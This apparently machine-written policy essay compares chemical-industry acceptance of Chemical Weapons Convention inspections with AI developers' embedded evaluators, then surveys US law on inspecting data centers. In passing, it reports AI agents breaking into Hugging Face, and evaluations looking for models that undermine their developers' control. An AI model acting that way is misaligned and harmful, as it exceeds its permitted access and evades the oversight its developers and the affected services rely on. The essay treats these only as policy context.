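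The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), whose 180 members owned more than 90% of U.S. chemical production capacity, began supporting a global ban on chemical weapons in 1978. Its members no longer made the weapons, so they had no sales to lose, and opposing a ban would have looked terrible. The association also wanted to help write a treaty rather than have one imposed on it. In 1987 its board formally committed the industry to work for the treaty, and executives from ten large companies met regularly with American officials to discuss the unsettled points.

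Chemical companies' main worry about inspections was trade secrets. International teams would include citizens of countries with competing chemical industries, and an expert can learn a lot from a plant's layout or reaction temperatures. Will Carpenter of Monsanto, who chaired the industry association's working group, said in January 1989 that "a good treaty means significant losses of information that we consider confidential."

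That September, about 400 delegates from more than 60 countries met in Canberra, where diplomats from the treaty negotiations talked with representatives of about 95% of the world's chemical production capacity. Trade associations from the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and Western Europe jointly promised to work for a ban. The conference also led to a forum of industry experts who met regularly in Geneva and advised the negotiators on how to inspect a commercial plant.

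Much of the chemical industry's advice ended up in the treaty. *CWC Industry Outreach III* (Burck and Snyder, 1995) reproduces the scripts that American officials used at seminars for chemical companies in six cities. The officials said that negotiators had repeatedly consulted the industry and defended its positions on confidential business information, limits on intrusiveness, and facility agreements. All three are in the final text. The officials had reason to flatter the companies, but the Office of Technology Assessment also credits the industry forum with several of these provisions.

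In June 1991 the industry asked for more inspections than governments wanted. The draft treaty concentrated on plants that handled the most suspicious chemicals, and most of these were in Western countries. The CMA and its foreign counterparts proposed random inspections of every plant in the world that could make chemical weapons or their ingredients. Inspectors would rarely visit any one plant, and foreign competitors would share the burden. The US government liked the idea at first, then realized that the plan would expose sensitive military sites to routine inspections, and pushed for narrower coverage. The negotiators still widened the inspections considerably.

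According to the Office of Technology Assessment, American negotiators often cited the chemical industry's trade secrets, although protecting military secrets from foreign inspectors was a much greater problem in the talks. A government may find it convenient to blame companies for its own reluctance. If the American or Chinese government claims that its AI developers could never accept inspectors, the other side should ask to hear that from the developers themselves.

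### What the trial inspections showed

The CMA tested the proposed rules in seven full trial inspections at chemical facilities, according to *Industry, business support CWC* (White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997). The working group said the trials confirmed strong protections against industrial espionage and unreasonable searches. The association also tested the reporting forms and found the requirements manageable.

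But both organizations were campaigning for ratification at the time. At a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing on 15 April 1997, the association's president, Frederick Webber, gave the conclusion of these tests but did not say what the mock inspectors had learned.

Another witness, Kathleen Bailey of the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, described a government-sponsored mock inspection at a plant that made rocket propellant. Analysts used samples taken outside the building to work out which chemicals were in the propellant and much of how the plant made it, all of which was classified. She added that her laboratory had recovered classified information from a sampling instrument even after decontamination, and that an inspector could collect air or water samples with a device disguised as a ballpoint pen.

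William Reinsch, a Commerce Department official, replied that escorts had procedures for controlling the instruments, and that managed access would keep inspectors away from a company's secrets. Bailey correctly answered that keeping inspectors out of a room doesn't help if they can take the sample outdoors. She also pointed out that Webber's protections mostly concerned routine inspections, while she was worried about challenge inspections of defense contractors, drug companies and laboratories like her own.

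The findings are compatible, since the company trials showed that a plant could host inspectors without much disruption, while the propellant test showed what a hostile inspector could take away. A trial at a data center should test both disruption and leakage. Some members of the visiting team should follow the inspection procedure while others try, without the hosts' knowledge, to leave with a training method.

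### What the companies stood to gain

Webber told the senators that his board had just signed a letter urging ratification. One of the signatories was the head of Hercules, the company whose Utah missile plant had hosted Soviet inspectors from 1988. Hosting them evidently hadn't turned its management against arms control.

By then the industry had a new reason to support the CWC, which was about to take effect with or without the United States. The treaty restricts members' trade with non-members in some of the chemicals on its lists. Governments had meant this rule to put pressure on rogue states, but it would also hurt American companies if the Senate refused to ratify.

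The association's estimates of the damage kept changing. In September 1996 it said $600 million a year in exports was at risk. The following March it said lost sales would be at most $227 million. At the hearing, Webber corrected the figure to between $500 million and $600 million in combined imports and exports. Senator Jesse Helms, the committee's chairman and a leading opponent of the treaty, asked whether the association chose whatever figure would excite people.

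Helms also said that one pesticide, Amiton, accounted for more than half of the latest figure, and that its buyers were mostly in countries outside the treaty. If so, those sales were a poor argument for ratification. The United States could have kept selling Amiton to non-members by staying out of the treaty, but joining would eventually have ended those sales unless the buyers joined too. Webber had no answer ready and promised an analysis, which wasn't available when the committee printed its record.

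The lost trade would have been small. Webber said that the industry exported more than $60 billion a year, so even if all $600 million had been exports, the loss would have been about 1% of the total. The association had also supported a ban since 1978, long before anyone could calculate such losses. Reputation and the chance to shape the rules better explain its long campaign, though the threat to trade helps explain why it pressed so hard in 1997.

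Opponents suspected a less respectable motive, that companies wanted to sell dangerous chemicals to rogue states. Webber rejected this at the hearing and complained that the publisher Steve Forbes had spoken of "blood money." The treaty didn't require the United States to drop its export controls. But in 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment had predicted that the treaty might eventually loosen controls on trade with other members, and had called this a strong incentive for the industry to support it. Webber's indignation was probably sincere, but companies did stand to gain from easier exports.

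Another objection was that the association spoke mainly for large companies. Helms said it had 191 members, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses and perhaps 8,000. He quoted Donald Rumsfeld's warning that big companies can cope with regulations that keep smaller competitors out of the market. Reinsch gave lower figures. He expected about 2,000 plant sites to file declarations, most of them on a three-page form, and about 40 to receive a routine inspection each year. Another White House fact sheet, *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, put the number of companies likely to face routine inspections at about 140, many of them association members. The companies that would bear most of the burden were therefore well represented among the treaty's supporters.

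Small companies still had a fair complaint about inspections, because a firm with a few specialized products has more to lose from one observant inspector than a conglomerate with hundreds. Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Houston firm, worried that a visitor who saw how the company arranged its equipment and at what temperature it ran could copy its processes. He didn't find the paperwork especially onerous.

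Eleven years after the hearing, the International Council of Chemical Associations reported no major problems with how inspectors had protected confidential information. Its paper for a 2008 review of the treaty, *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, also reaffirmed the industry's support. Companies might not have noticed a successful theft, and they had no experience of the challenge inspections that worried Bailey. Still, if they had been losing valuable secrets through routine inspections, their associations would have had good reason to complain.

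### Why the biological protocol failed

In 1995 the members of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to add the inspection rules the treaty lacked. Under the draft, states would have declared certain laboratories and factories, inspectors would have visited a random selection of them, and states could have requested investigations of suspected violations. The American drug industry opposed the routine visits. In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft, and the negotiations collapsed. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the draft would do little to catch violators and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

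Yet the drug industry hadn't objected to inspections in principle. In 1997 its main American association and the biotechnology industry's association had both supported ratifying the CWC, according to the White House working group. The CWC placed a relatively light burden on their members, because its declaration rules exempted plants that made organic chemicals through biological processes. The biological protocol would have focused its inspections on those plants.

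Inspectors at drug plants could have taken living microbes or cells that a company had spent years improving. Many drugs are made from these, and a thief who obtains a few can grow more. A stolen biological sample can therefore sometimes supply the means of production itself, whereas a chemical sample can reveal a recipe. Bad publicity was another risk. Bailey argued at the 1997 hearing that publicity from an inspection can hurt an innocent company, and she cited an exchange of visits between American and Russian drug plants as evidence.

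Chemical companies had more to gain from a treaty than drug companies did. They wanted to shed their association with poison gas, and they faced trade restrictions if the United States stayed out of the CWC. Drug companies had no comparable scandal, and the biological draft had nothing as strong as the CWC's limits on trade with non-members. Familiarity with inspectors doesn't explain why the two industries responded differently, because the US Food and Drug Administration already inspected drug factories, and their staff were at least as used to inspectors as chemical workers were.

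The American government's position probably mattered most. Presidents Reagan, Bush and Clinton all backed the chemical treaty, and Congress had voted in 1985 to end production of chemical weapons and begin destroying the stockpile. In 2001, the administration had its own reasons to reject the biological protocol, including protecting the secrecy of its biodefense work. Industry support made the chemical treaty easier to ratify, but it might not have saved the biological protocol. Negotiators of an AI agreement shouldn't assume that persuading the developers will also persuade the government.

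### What AI developers had accepted by late 2026

AI developers have already held something like the chemical industry's trial inspections. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, so that it could assess whether AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. The four competitors accepted the same outside examination even though no law required it. But METR examined only models and did not check what data centers had computed.

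OpenAI kept tight control over later work. METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation before METR published it in June (METR 2026).

The companies promised more after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this and spoke of "employee-like access." The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, welcomed both statements and others by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. It asked for evaluators that no AI company owns or governs, whose pay doesn't depend on their findings, and who can disclose what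 access they received.

Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR's staff had begun work with employee-like access. Reuters gave the details in a report that NDTV published as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Six METR employees have office space, company computers, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted information. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, has a narrower job and needs permission to publish.

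OpenAI followed on 16 November, naming four organizations as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months inside the company looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors may see source code, training data and partly trained models, depending on the task.

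Apollo's staff have less access than employees do. They can hold substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved, and none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information to protect its intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from a conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

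Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had fired from its safety staff, called Altman's original promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI responded that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organizations but rightly concludes that the program doesn't meet Altman's commitment. Still, four outside teams working inside the company would have been hard to imagine in June, when its lawyers were approving METR's posts.

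Other arrangements cover more companies or have legal force. The table shows who would do the examining under each.

| Arrangement | Who examines the company | What obliges the company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge | METR, with smaller roles for SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture | Its own promise |
| OpenAI's pledge | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire | Its own promise |
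| White House accord | Outside auditors or evaluators working with the company | Nothing enforceable |
| Illinois law, from January 2028 | Private independent auditors | State law |
| European Union's AI Act | The European Commission or experts it appoints | EU law, with fines |

None of these arrangements lets in officials of a rival state. The European one comes closest, because it gives a foreign public authority power over American developers. The Commission can demand documents about a general-purpose model and evaluate the model, if necessary by asking for its source code. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers concern the model and don't include a general right to search data centers.

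American companies put up with European access requirements partly because they want to sell there, which is already a small version of trading access for permission. But the EU is not a military rival of the United States, and a developer that discloses its code to the European Commission doesn't expect a Chinese competitor to receive it.

### How the industries compare

| | Chemical companies | Drug companies | AI developers |
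|---|---|---|---|
| **What a visitor could steal** | Recipes and operating conditions | Recipes and living production cells | Training methods and, with the right equipment, weights |
| **Existing regulation** | Heavy, with regular inspections | Heavy, with regular inspections | Light, with outside scrutiny mostly voluntary |
| **Number of firms** | About 140 in the US likely to face routine inspections | Hundreds in the American trade associations | Perhaps 5 to 10 worldwide at the frontier |
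| **Gain from the agreement** | Better reputation, a say in the rules, protected trade | Little beyond the public benefit | Permission to resume frontier training |

Like drug companies, AI developers could lose a great deal from a single theft. A large chemical company has many products, so an inspector who learns one process could expose only a small part of its business. An AI developer may depend on a few leading models that share the same training methods. Those methods are harder to protect than model weights, so companies will probably let inspectors count their chips long before they let them read their code.

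The shortage of existing regulation is easier to fix. Chemical plants already had staff who knew how to escort officials and answer auditors. The International Council of Chemical Associations notes that documents prepared for quality audits can sometimes replace confidential records during a treaty inspection. AI developers are now gaining similar experience with embedded evaluators. An audit for Illinois could also produce records that treaty inspectors would need later, if Illinois officials and the inspectors agreed on a format.

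Chemical companies have also dealt with a problem that cloud providers face. The manager of an industrial park may have no control over the tenants' plants and no right to show them to inspectors. Some tenants sign contracts that authorize the manager to file declarations and provide access on their behalf. A cloud provider could put a similar clause in its customers' contracts.

AI developers would be easier to consult because there are few of them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates that governments could concentrate on 5 to 10 of the world's largest companies, so all of them could send engineers to the negotiations. But each company's refusal would matter more. At the 1997 hearing, Bailey read out a worried letter from Sterling Chemicals, a member of Webber's association, but the association had nearly 200 other members, so the letter made little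 difference. If one of five frontier developers refused inspectors, the other four would object to letting it keep its secrets while they exposed theirs.

The industries differ most in what the agreement would require them to give up. Chemical companies supported a ban on something they no longer sold, whereas AI developers would have to stop training the models on which their future sales depend. Inspections would then let them resume. A developer might therefore oppose the halt but support inspections once the halt was in force. Permission to train would be worth far more to a halted developer than the 1% of exports that the chemical industry stood to lose.

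That incentive would vary between companies. The developer with the best model when training stopped could keep selling it, and might prefer a long halt over inspections that let its competitors catch up. A company slightly behind would have more reason to accept inspections. If the leader refused, governments could make its access to new chips conditional on accepting inspectors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes conditional chip access as an incentive to comply with domestic rules.

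The chemical industry had almost 20 years to get used to the idea, from its first support for a ban in 1978 to the Senate hearing. Negotiators of an AI agreement are unlikely to have that long, so they should start trials at data centers with domestic inspectors and bring in companies' engineers before settling the inspection rules. The terms of the embedded evaluations already show where disputes will arise. Anthropic lets evaluators see much that it won't publish, and lists information about computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive material. But inspectors enforcing a limit on computation would have to tell an international agency, and perhaps a rival government, whether the company had exceeded it. They would also need to re-run samples of the training, which is impossible without the model's architecture. Anthropic withholds the architecture even from METR, so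 machines would have to do the re-runs without revealing it to anyone.

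## United States law on foreign inspection of private facilities

Inspecting an American company's facility raises few legal questions if the company agrees, because officials don't need a warrant when the owner consents. If the company refuses, the government needs a law that lets it require the inspection and, in most cases, a judge's approval. How hard these are to get depends partly on how the United States committed to allowing inspections.

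### Three ways to make the commitment

| Route | What it takes | What it can require of a private company |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two thirds of the senators present | Usually nothing until Congress also passes an implementing law |
| Agreement approved by both houses | A majority in the House, in practice 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature | Declarations, record-keeping and inspections, if the approving law includes them |
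| Executive action alone | The president's decision | Only what existing laws already let officials demand |

The treaty route takes longer than Senate approval alone. The Chemical Weapons Convention places its obligations on governments, so Congress had to pass a separate law before officials could take international inspectors into a private plant against the owner's wishes. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, but Congress didn't pass the law until October 1998. For those 18 months, the United States was obliged to allow inspections that it had no law to enforce. Under an AI treaty, China should insist that the American law be in force before any American company resumes training.

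An agreement approved by both houses avoids this gap, because a single law can approve the agreement and create the powers to carry it out. President Nixon used this route in 1972 for an interim limit on long-range missiles. It also requires fewer Senate votes than a treaty. If all 56 Democrats in the new Senate voted in favor, it would need four Republicans instead of 11.

In its resolution approving the CWC, the U.S. Senate (1997) declared that it would consider agreements limiting American armaments in a militarily significant way only as treaties. The Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification* explains that such declarations are meant to discourage presidents from seeking simple majorities in both houses instead. The declaration doesn't bind later Senates, and a limit on commercial training runs isn't obviously a limit on armaments. The Senate would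 have a stronger objection if the agreement also covered military clusters, as a serious halt would have to.

Without Congress, a president can promise other governments a great deal but can require little of companies. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld the agreement that freed the American hostages in Iran, even though the agreement disposed of Iranian assets that American creditors were pursuing. But the Court relied partly on powers that Congress had already given the president, and existing laws provide less authority for inspections. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Reporting a training run to the US government is also a much smaller demand than admitting Chinese inspectors. Without a new law, a president would mostly depend on companies' consent,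 as the White House accord of September 2026 does.

None of the three routes exempts an agreement from the Constitution. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), Justice Black wrote that no agreement with a foreign nation can free the government from constitutional limits. The law professor Ronald Rotunda (1998), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Political and Constitutional Issues*, recounts an exchange from the Supreme Court argument about the hostage agreement. Justice Rehnquist asked whether the United States would be liable if the agreement had forbidden Americans to criticize the Ayatollah, and a lawyer defending the agreement said yes. The Court did not accept that view.

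### The delayed vote on the chemical treaty

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the CWC by 12 votes to 6 in April 1996, and the full Senate planned to take it up on 12 September. The day before, Bob Dole, the Republican presidential candidate, said he would support the treaty only if American intelligence agencies had high confidence that they could detect violations and if it included countries such as Iraq, Iran and North Korea. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate OK of Chemical Weapons Pact Not Assured* reported that about 25 senators opposed the treaty and that enough others were leaning against it to leave the White House short of the 67 votes it needed. The White House asked the Senate to postpone the vote.

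Senator Claiborne Pell, who supported the convention, complained that Dole's first condition was impossible to meet. According to the Congressional Record's *Deferral of Action on Chemical Weapons Convention* (1996), he said that anyone can make chemical weapons in a small space with simple equipment, so no intelligence chief could promise to find them all. Pell wanted a lower standard, under which the United States would detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond. Senators would have the same argument about AI. No official could honestly promise to find every hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, but one might promise to find any cluster big enough for its owner to overtake American companies within a year.

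The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect. The treaty would have failed if eight supporters had voted against it. The resolution contained 28 conditions that supporters and opponents had agreed on. The Senate dropped five others that would have kept the president from ratifying the treaty or caused problems after ratification. One of the five would have required him to certify high confidence in detecting a single metric ton of illegal chemical agent within a year.

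Several of the surviving conditions concern inspections:

- If an owner refuses consent, officials must get an administrative warrant for a routine inspection and a criminal warrant for a challenge inspection.
- Samples collected in the United States may not go to a foreign laboratory.
- If an employee of the OPCW leaks an American company's secrets and causes it losses, the organisation must waive that person's legal immunity or settle the matter, or lose half of the annual American contribution to its regular budget.
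- American intelligence may go to the OPCW only under procedures that protect its sources, unless the head of the CIA grants a waiver.
- Nothing in the treaty authorizes action that the Constitution forbids, "as interpreted by the United States."

Another condition requires the president to urgently seek a challenge inspection of any member country that he determines is violating the treaty in a way that threatens American security. The United States has accused Sudan of violations, but this has not led to a challenge inspection. A president can apparently avoid the duty by never making the formal determination. Congress could write a similar duty into an AI law, but it would probably have as little effect.

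### What kind of warrant an inspector needs

Two days before the planned vote in 1996, Richard Shiffrin of the Justice Department told a Senate subcommittee how inspections could comply with the Fourth Amendment. The department's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996) describes what would happen in three situations.

Shiffrin expected most owners to consent, since the chemical industry supported the treaty. If the owner of a declared plant refused, officials would ask a judge for an administrative warrant. They would have to show that they had chosen the plant under reasonable, neutral standards and that the inspection would stay within set limits, but they wouldn't need to suspect the company of wrongdoing. Shiffrin thought judges would readily grant these warrants, because chemical plants were already subject to several environmental laws and the owner of a declared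 plant would know that inspectors might come.

An undeclared site would be harder to inspect. It probably wouldn't belong to the chemical industry, so a judge might refuse an administrative warrant. Officials might then need a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. Without enough evidence, the inspection wouldn't happen. Shiffrin argued that the United States would still be complying with the treaty, which lets a state take its constitutional obligations into account. He was probably right, but the country that requested the inspection would learn nothing about the suspicious building.

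Hersey and Ventura (1998), in *Challenging Challenge Inspections*, argued that challenge inspections would be impractical because the government would rarely have enough evidence for a valid warrant. They also criticized a provision in an early version of the implementing bill that would have stopped judges from blocking unconstitutional inspections. Congress left that provision out of the inspection rules it passed, but the rules require criminal warrants, so the difficulty of gathering enough evidence remains.

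### Whether data centers are closely regulated

Shiffrin's argument relied partly on the idea of a closely regulated industry. The Supreme Court lets officials inspect some businesses in such industries without a warrant if the inspections follow a regular program that limits officials' discretion. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), it applied this rule to a yard that dismantled cars.

The Supreme Court has since read the category of closely regulated industries narrowly. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), hotel owners challenged an ordinance that made them show their guest registers to the police on demand, and the Court struck it down 5–4. Justice Sotomayor wrote for the majority that the Court had recognized only four such industries in 45 years: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Hotels did not qualify, she reasoned, because running one posed no clear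 and significant risk to the public, and many ordinary businesses also had to have licenses and meet sanitary standards.

By that standard, data centers aren't closely regulated today. They have to follow building codes and environmental rules, but these have little to do with what their chips compute. It is easier to argue that data centers are dangerous. A lawyer for the government could cite the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, although a data-center operator's lawyer would answer that most data centers only store files and serve websites. A law limited to large clusters of AI chips would therefore be easier to defend than one covering all data centers.

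The government can get an administrative warrant to inspect a business even if its industry isn't closely regulated. Close regulation matters mainly if inspectors have to enter without a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to let federal safety inspectors search an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho without a warrant, but it said they could get an administrative one by showing that they had chosen the business under a neutral plan. Officials should likewise be able to get one for a data center once Congress has passed a law with suitable standards.

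A licensing law would make both kinds of inspection easier to defend. Congress could require a license for any cluster above a certain size. The operator would declare its chips, keep sealed logs and expect a set number of randomly timed visits each year. It would know in advance what inspectors could look at, and officials couldn't single it out arbitrarily. The Supreme Court took a similar view of federally licensed gun dealers in 1972, reasoning that they accept the license knowing that inspections come with it.

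The newness of such a law would not necessarily make it unconstitutional. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which concerned mines, the Court rejected the idea that only industries with a long history of regulation could be inspected without a warrant. It reasoned that such a rule would always require warrants for a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power, however careful the inspection program. *Patel* has since made judges more cautious, so Congress would still be wise to provide for warrants.

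How well the inspections catch violations may also matter in court. Rotunda cites *Chandler v. Miller* (1997), in which the Supreme Court rejected Georgia's drug tests for political candidates partly because drug users could easily avoid detection by abstaining for a while. He compares this to the CWC's rule that inspectors may search trucks leaving a site but not private cars. The comparison is strained, since a drug test is a search of a person's body. But if judges have to decide whether a warrantless inspection is reasonable, and inspectors can examine declared data centers but have no means of finding hidden ones, a company could argue that the program intrudes on honest operators while missing dishonest ones.

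Permanent monitors, such as cameras and log recorders, raise a further problem because they collect information continuously. In 2023 a federal appeals court struck down a rule that required charter fishing boats to carry satellite trackers, partly because officials hadn't properly answered Fourth Amendment objections. An AI law should therefore explain why occasional visits aren't enough. A good reason is that a cluster can finish a forbidden training run between visits.

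### The 1998 implementing law

Congress wrote the Senate's conditions into law and added more protections for companies. The U.S. Code's *Inspections* lets an owner withhold consent "for any reason or no reason," and a facility agreement can't take that right away. Willfully obstructing an authorized inspection is a crime or civil offense, but if the owner refuses consent, the inspection isn't authorized until a judge issues a warrant.

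The law requires a criminal warrant for every challenge inspection without consent, which is stricter than the Justice Department had thought necessary. Shiffrin believed that an administrative warrant would be enough at a declared plant. Under the law, a declared plant is harder to enter when it has been accused of a violation than when it has been selected at random.

The table shows what some of the other provisions would mean if Congress copied them for AI.

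| Rule for chemical inspections | Effect of the same rule at a data center |
|---|---|
| An FBI agent accompanies the inspectors, while staff of the environmental and workplace-safety agencies may not | The company needn't fear fines for unrelated offenses, but a visit could lead to a criminal case |
| Inspectors may not examine research, pricing or personnel data unless the treaty requires it | Training code and logs would be off limits unless the agreement named them |
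| No sample may leave the country for analysis | Re-running work in a sealed room on site would comply, but sending weights to an agency abroad would not |
| The president may object to an individual inspector, and no court can review the objection | Washington could exclude a suspected spy quickly, or delay an inspection by objecting to many people |
| The president may refuse any inspection that may threaten national security | No rival could count on getting into any particular site |

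The rule on research data would harm an AI agreement the most. Inspectors can usually check a chemical plant's production without reading about next year's products, but the training run they need to check at an AI developer is itself research. The agreement would have to list the logs, code and data that inspectors or their machines may use for the exception for treaty requirements to apply.

The ban on foreign analysis of samples would be a smaller obstacle, but Congress would have to specify that the fingerprints and verdicts sent to the inspectorate don't count as samples. Otherwise a company could sue to block the hourly log fingerprints that any later inspection would depend on.

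The president's power to refuse an inspection is the most serious of these provisions. The CWC gives a state no right to refuse a challenge inspection on security grounds, so a president who used this power would probably break the treaty, even though American law allows it.

### Whether the exceptions were worth it

Some supporters of the CWC complained that the United States, after demanding the toughest inspections in the 1980s, had invited other countries to write their own exceptions. If the United States can refuse an inspection for security reasons, Iran or Russia can too. An opponent of one of the five rejected conditions had made a similar argument during the 1997 debate. The condition would have barred every inspector from any country that supported terrorism or had broken American nonproliferation law. The opponent warned that other governments would retaliate by rejecting all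 American inspectors, whom the United States wanted to take the lead in finding violations (Congressional Record, 1997).

Roger Pilon of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, testified that requiring warrants might make the treaty's inspections constitutional, but that the inspections would be useless to the United States if other countries also required warrants. He concluded that the Senate should reject the treaty. A supporter could accept his reasoning and still conclude that an imperfect inspection system was better than none.

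It is hard to tell how much harm the American example did. Russia wanted to exempt former chemical weapons plants that it had converted to civilian use, according to *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* in Issues in Science and Technology. Russia had its own reasons for wanting this, regardless of what Congress did. No state has requested a challenge inspection, so no president has had to refuse one under the 1998 law.

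The usual defense of the exceptions, that the treaty would have failed without them, is plausible for the rules on warrants and samples, which were among the 28 conditions that the Senate approved with only seven votes to spare. It is weaker for the president's power to refuse inspections, which Congress added 18 months later, when the United States had already joined. That power can't have been needed for ratification, though it may have helped the implementing law to pass.

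Exceptions to inspection would matter more in an AI agreement than they do for chemical weapons. The United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons, so other countries had limited reason to suspect it of cheating. China would have strong reason to suspect that American companies were still training frontier models. If the president could refuse any inspection, China would demand the same right, and each side would have to assume that it could not inspect the data centers it most wanted to see.

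### Trade secrets and permission to train

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property. Rotunda therefore argued that if an inspector stole a company's secrets, the United States would have to pay, because it had let the inspector in. Before the 1998 law was passed, he urged Congress to create a procedure for such claims.

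The U.S. Congress has given companies a way to sue over secrets lost in inspections. A company that thinks it has lost a secret must give a year's notice before suing, during which the government seeks redress through diplomacy. If the company then presents enough initial evidence that an inspector took or disclosed the secret, the government has to prove otherwise. The law also bars people responsible for leaks from entering the United States, along with their spouses and minor children. A foreign government that knowingly encouraged a leak faces at least five years of sanctions, unless it pays full compensation or the president grants a waiver.

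Applying these rules to AI would be expensive. A court must consider, among other evidence, whether similar technology emerged elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. In chemistry, that might be a strong sign of theft. But AI companies often arrive at similar training methods within months of one another, so a similar method could appear elsewhere after almost any inspection, even if nothing was stolen. The government would then have to prove that a Chinese developer had found the method by itself, and the developer would be unlikely to provide the evidence. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring companies to register sealed descriptions of their most valuable methods before inspections begin, and by capping compensation for unregistered methods.

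*Monsanto* also contains the closest American precedent for exchanging access for permission. A company that wanted to sell a pesticide had to give the government its test data. The Court held that if companies knew from the law that officials might disclose the data, submitting it in return for permission to sell was a voluntary exchange, and the government didn't have to compensate them for the disclosure. Congress could try the same approach with a training license. An AI developer would cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Court refused to extend this reasoning to raisin growers because selling an ordinary, harmless product isn't a special benefit for the government to grant. A judge would have to decide whether frontier training was more like selling pesticides or selling raisins, and after the incidents of 2026, the government would have the stronger argument.

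Under the 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), the government cannot require anyone to give up a constitutional right, for any purpose related to the CWC, as a condition of receiving a federal contract or benefit. If Congress included the same rule in an AI law, officials couldn't refuse a training license to a company that insisted on a warrant for every visit. The existing rule applies only to chemical weapons, so Congress could leave it out of an AI law. It should do so deliberately, because the drafters are likely to start from the 1998 text.

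### Foreign officials and American power

Another constitutional objection is based on the Appointments Clause, which sets out how the United States chooses the officials who exercise federal power. Pilon endorsed the law professor John Yoo's argument that foreign inspectors can't carry out searches under federal law because they aren't responsible to the American people. To address this, Yoo proposed that a federal judge issue a warrant before each search.

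Congress adopted much of this solution in 1998. A designated American authority must approve each inspection, American officials must accompany the inspectors, and a judge decides whether they may enter if the owner objects. The inspectors observe and report, while American officials make every decision that binds the company.

The MIRI draft treaty on AI would be much harder to reconcile with the Appointments Clause. It requires a Chinese inspector to approve certain American training runs, which would let a foreign official stop something that American law otherwise allowed. The remedy is to have an American agency issue the permit after receiving the inspectors' findings, so that an American official is answerable for the decision. Chinese inspectors would still keep most of their influence, because China could treat a permit issued over its objections as a breach and respond under the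 agreement.

*Bond v. United States* (2014) is sometimes cited as a limit on what treaties can do inside the country. Carol Anne Bond had spread irritating chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was having a child with Bond's husband. Federal prosecutors charged her under the 1998 law, which makes it a crime to use a chemical weapon. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction because Congress had not made clear that the law covered local assaults. Three justices would have found the law unconstitutional as applied to her.

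*Bond* is a smaller obstacle to regulating AI than to prosecuting domestic quarrels. Operators of large data centers buy chips from other states and sell services across the country, so Congress can regulate the data centers as interstate commerce without relying on a treaty. *Bond* is mainly a reason to draft carefully. If Congress wants to limit training runs above a certain size, it should state that size in the law and avoid a vague ban on dangerous AI that a prosecutor could apply to a student with a laptop.

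### The American exclusion from nuclear inspections

The United States dealt with military secrets more openly when it accepted the Additional Protocol, the IAEA's broader inspection agreement. It signed its version in 1998, the Senate approved it in 2004, Congress passed an implementing law in 2006, and the protocol took effect in January 2009.

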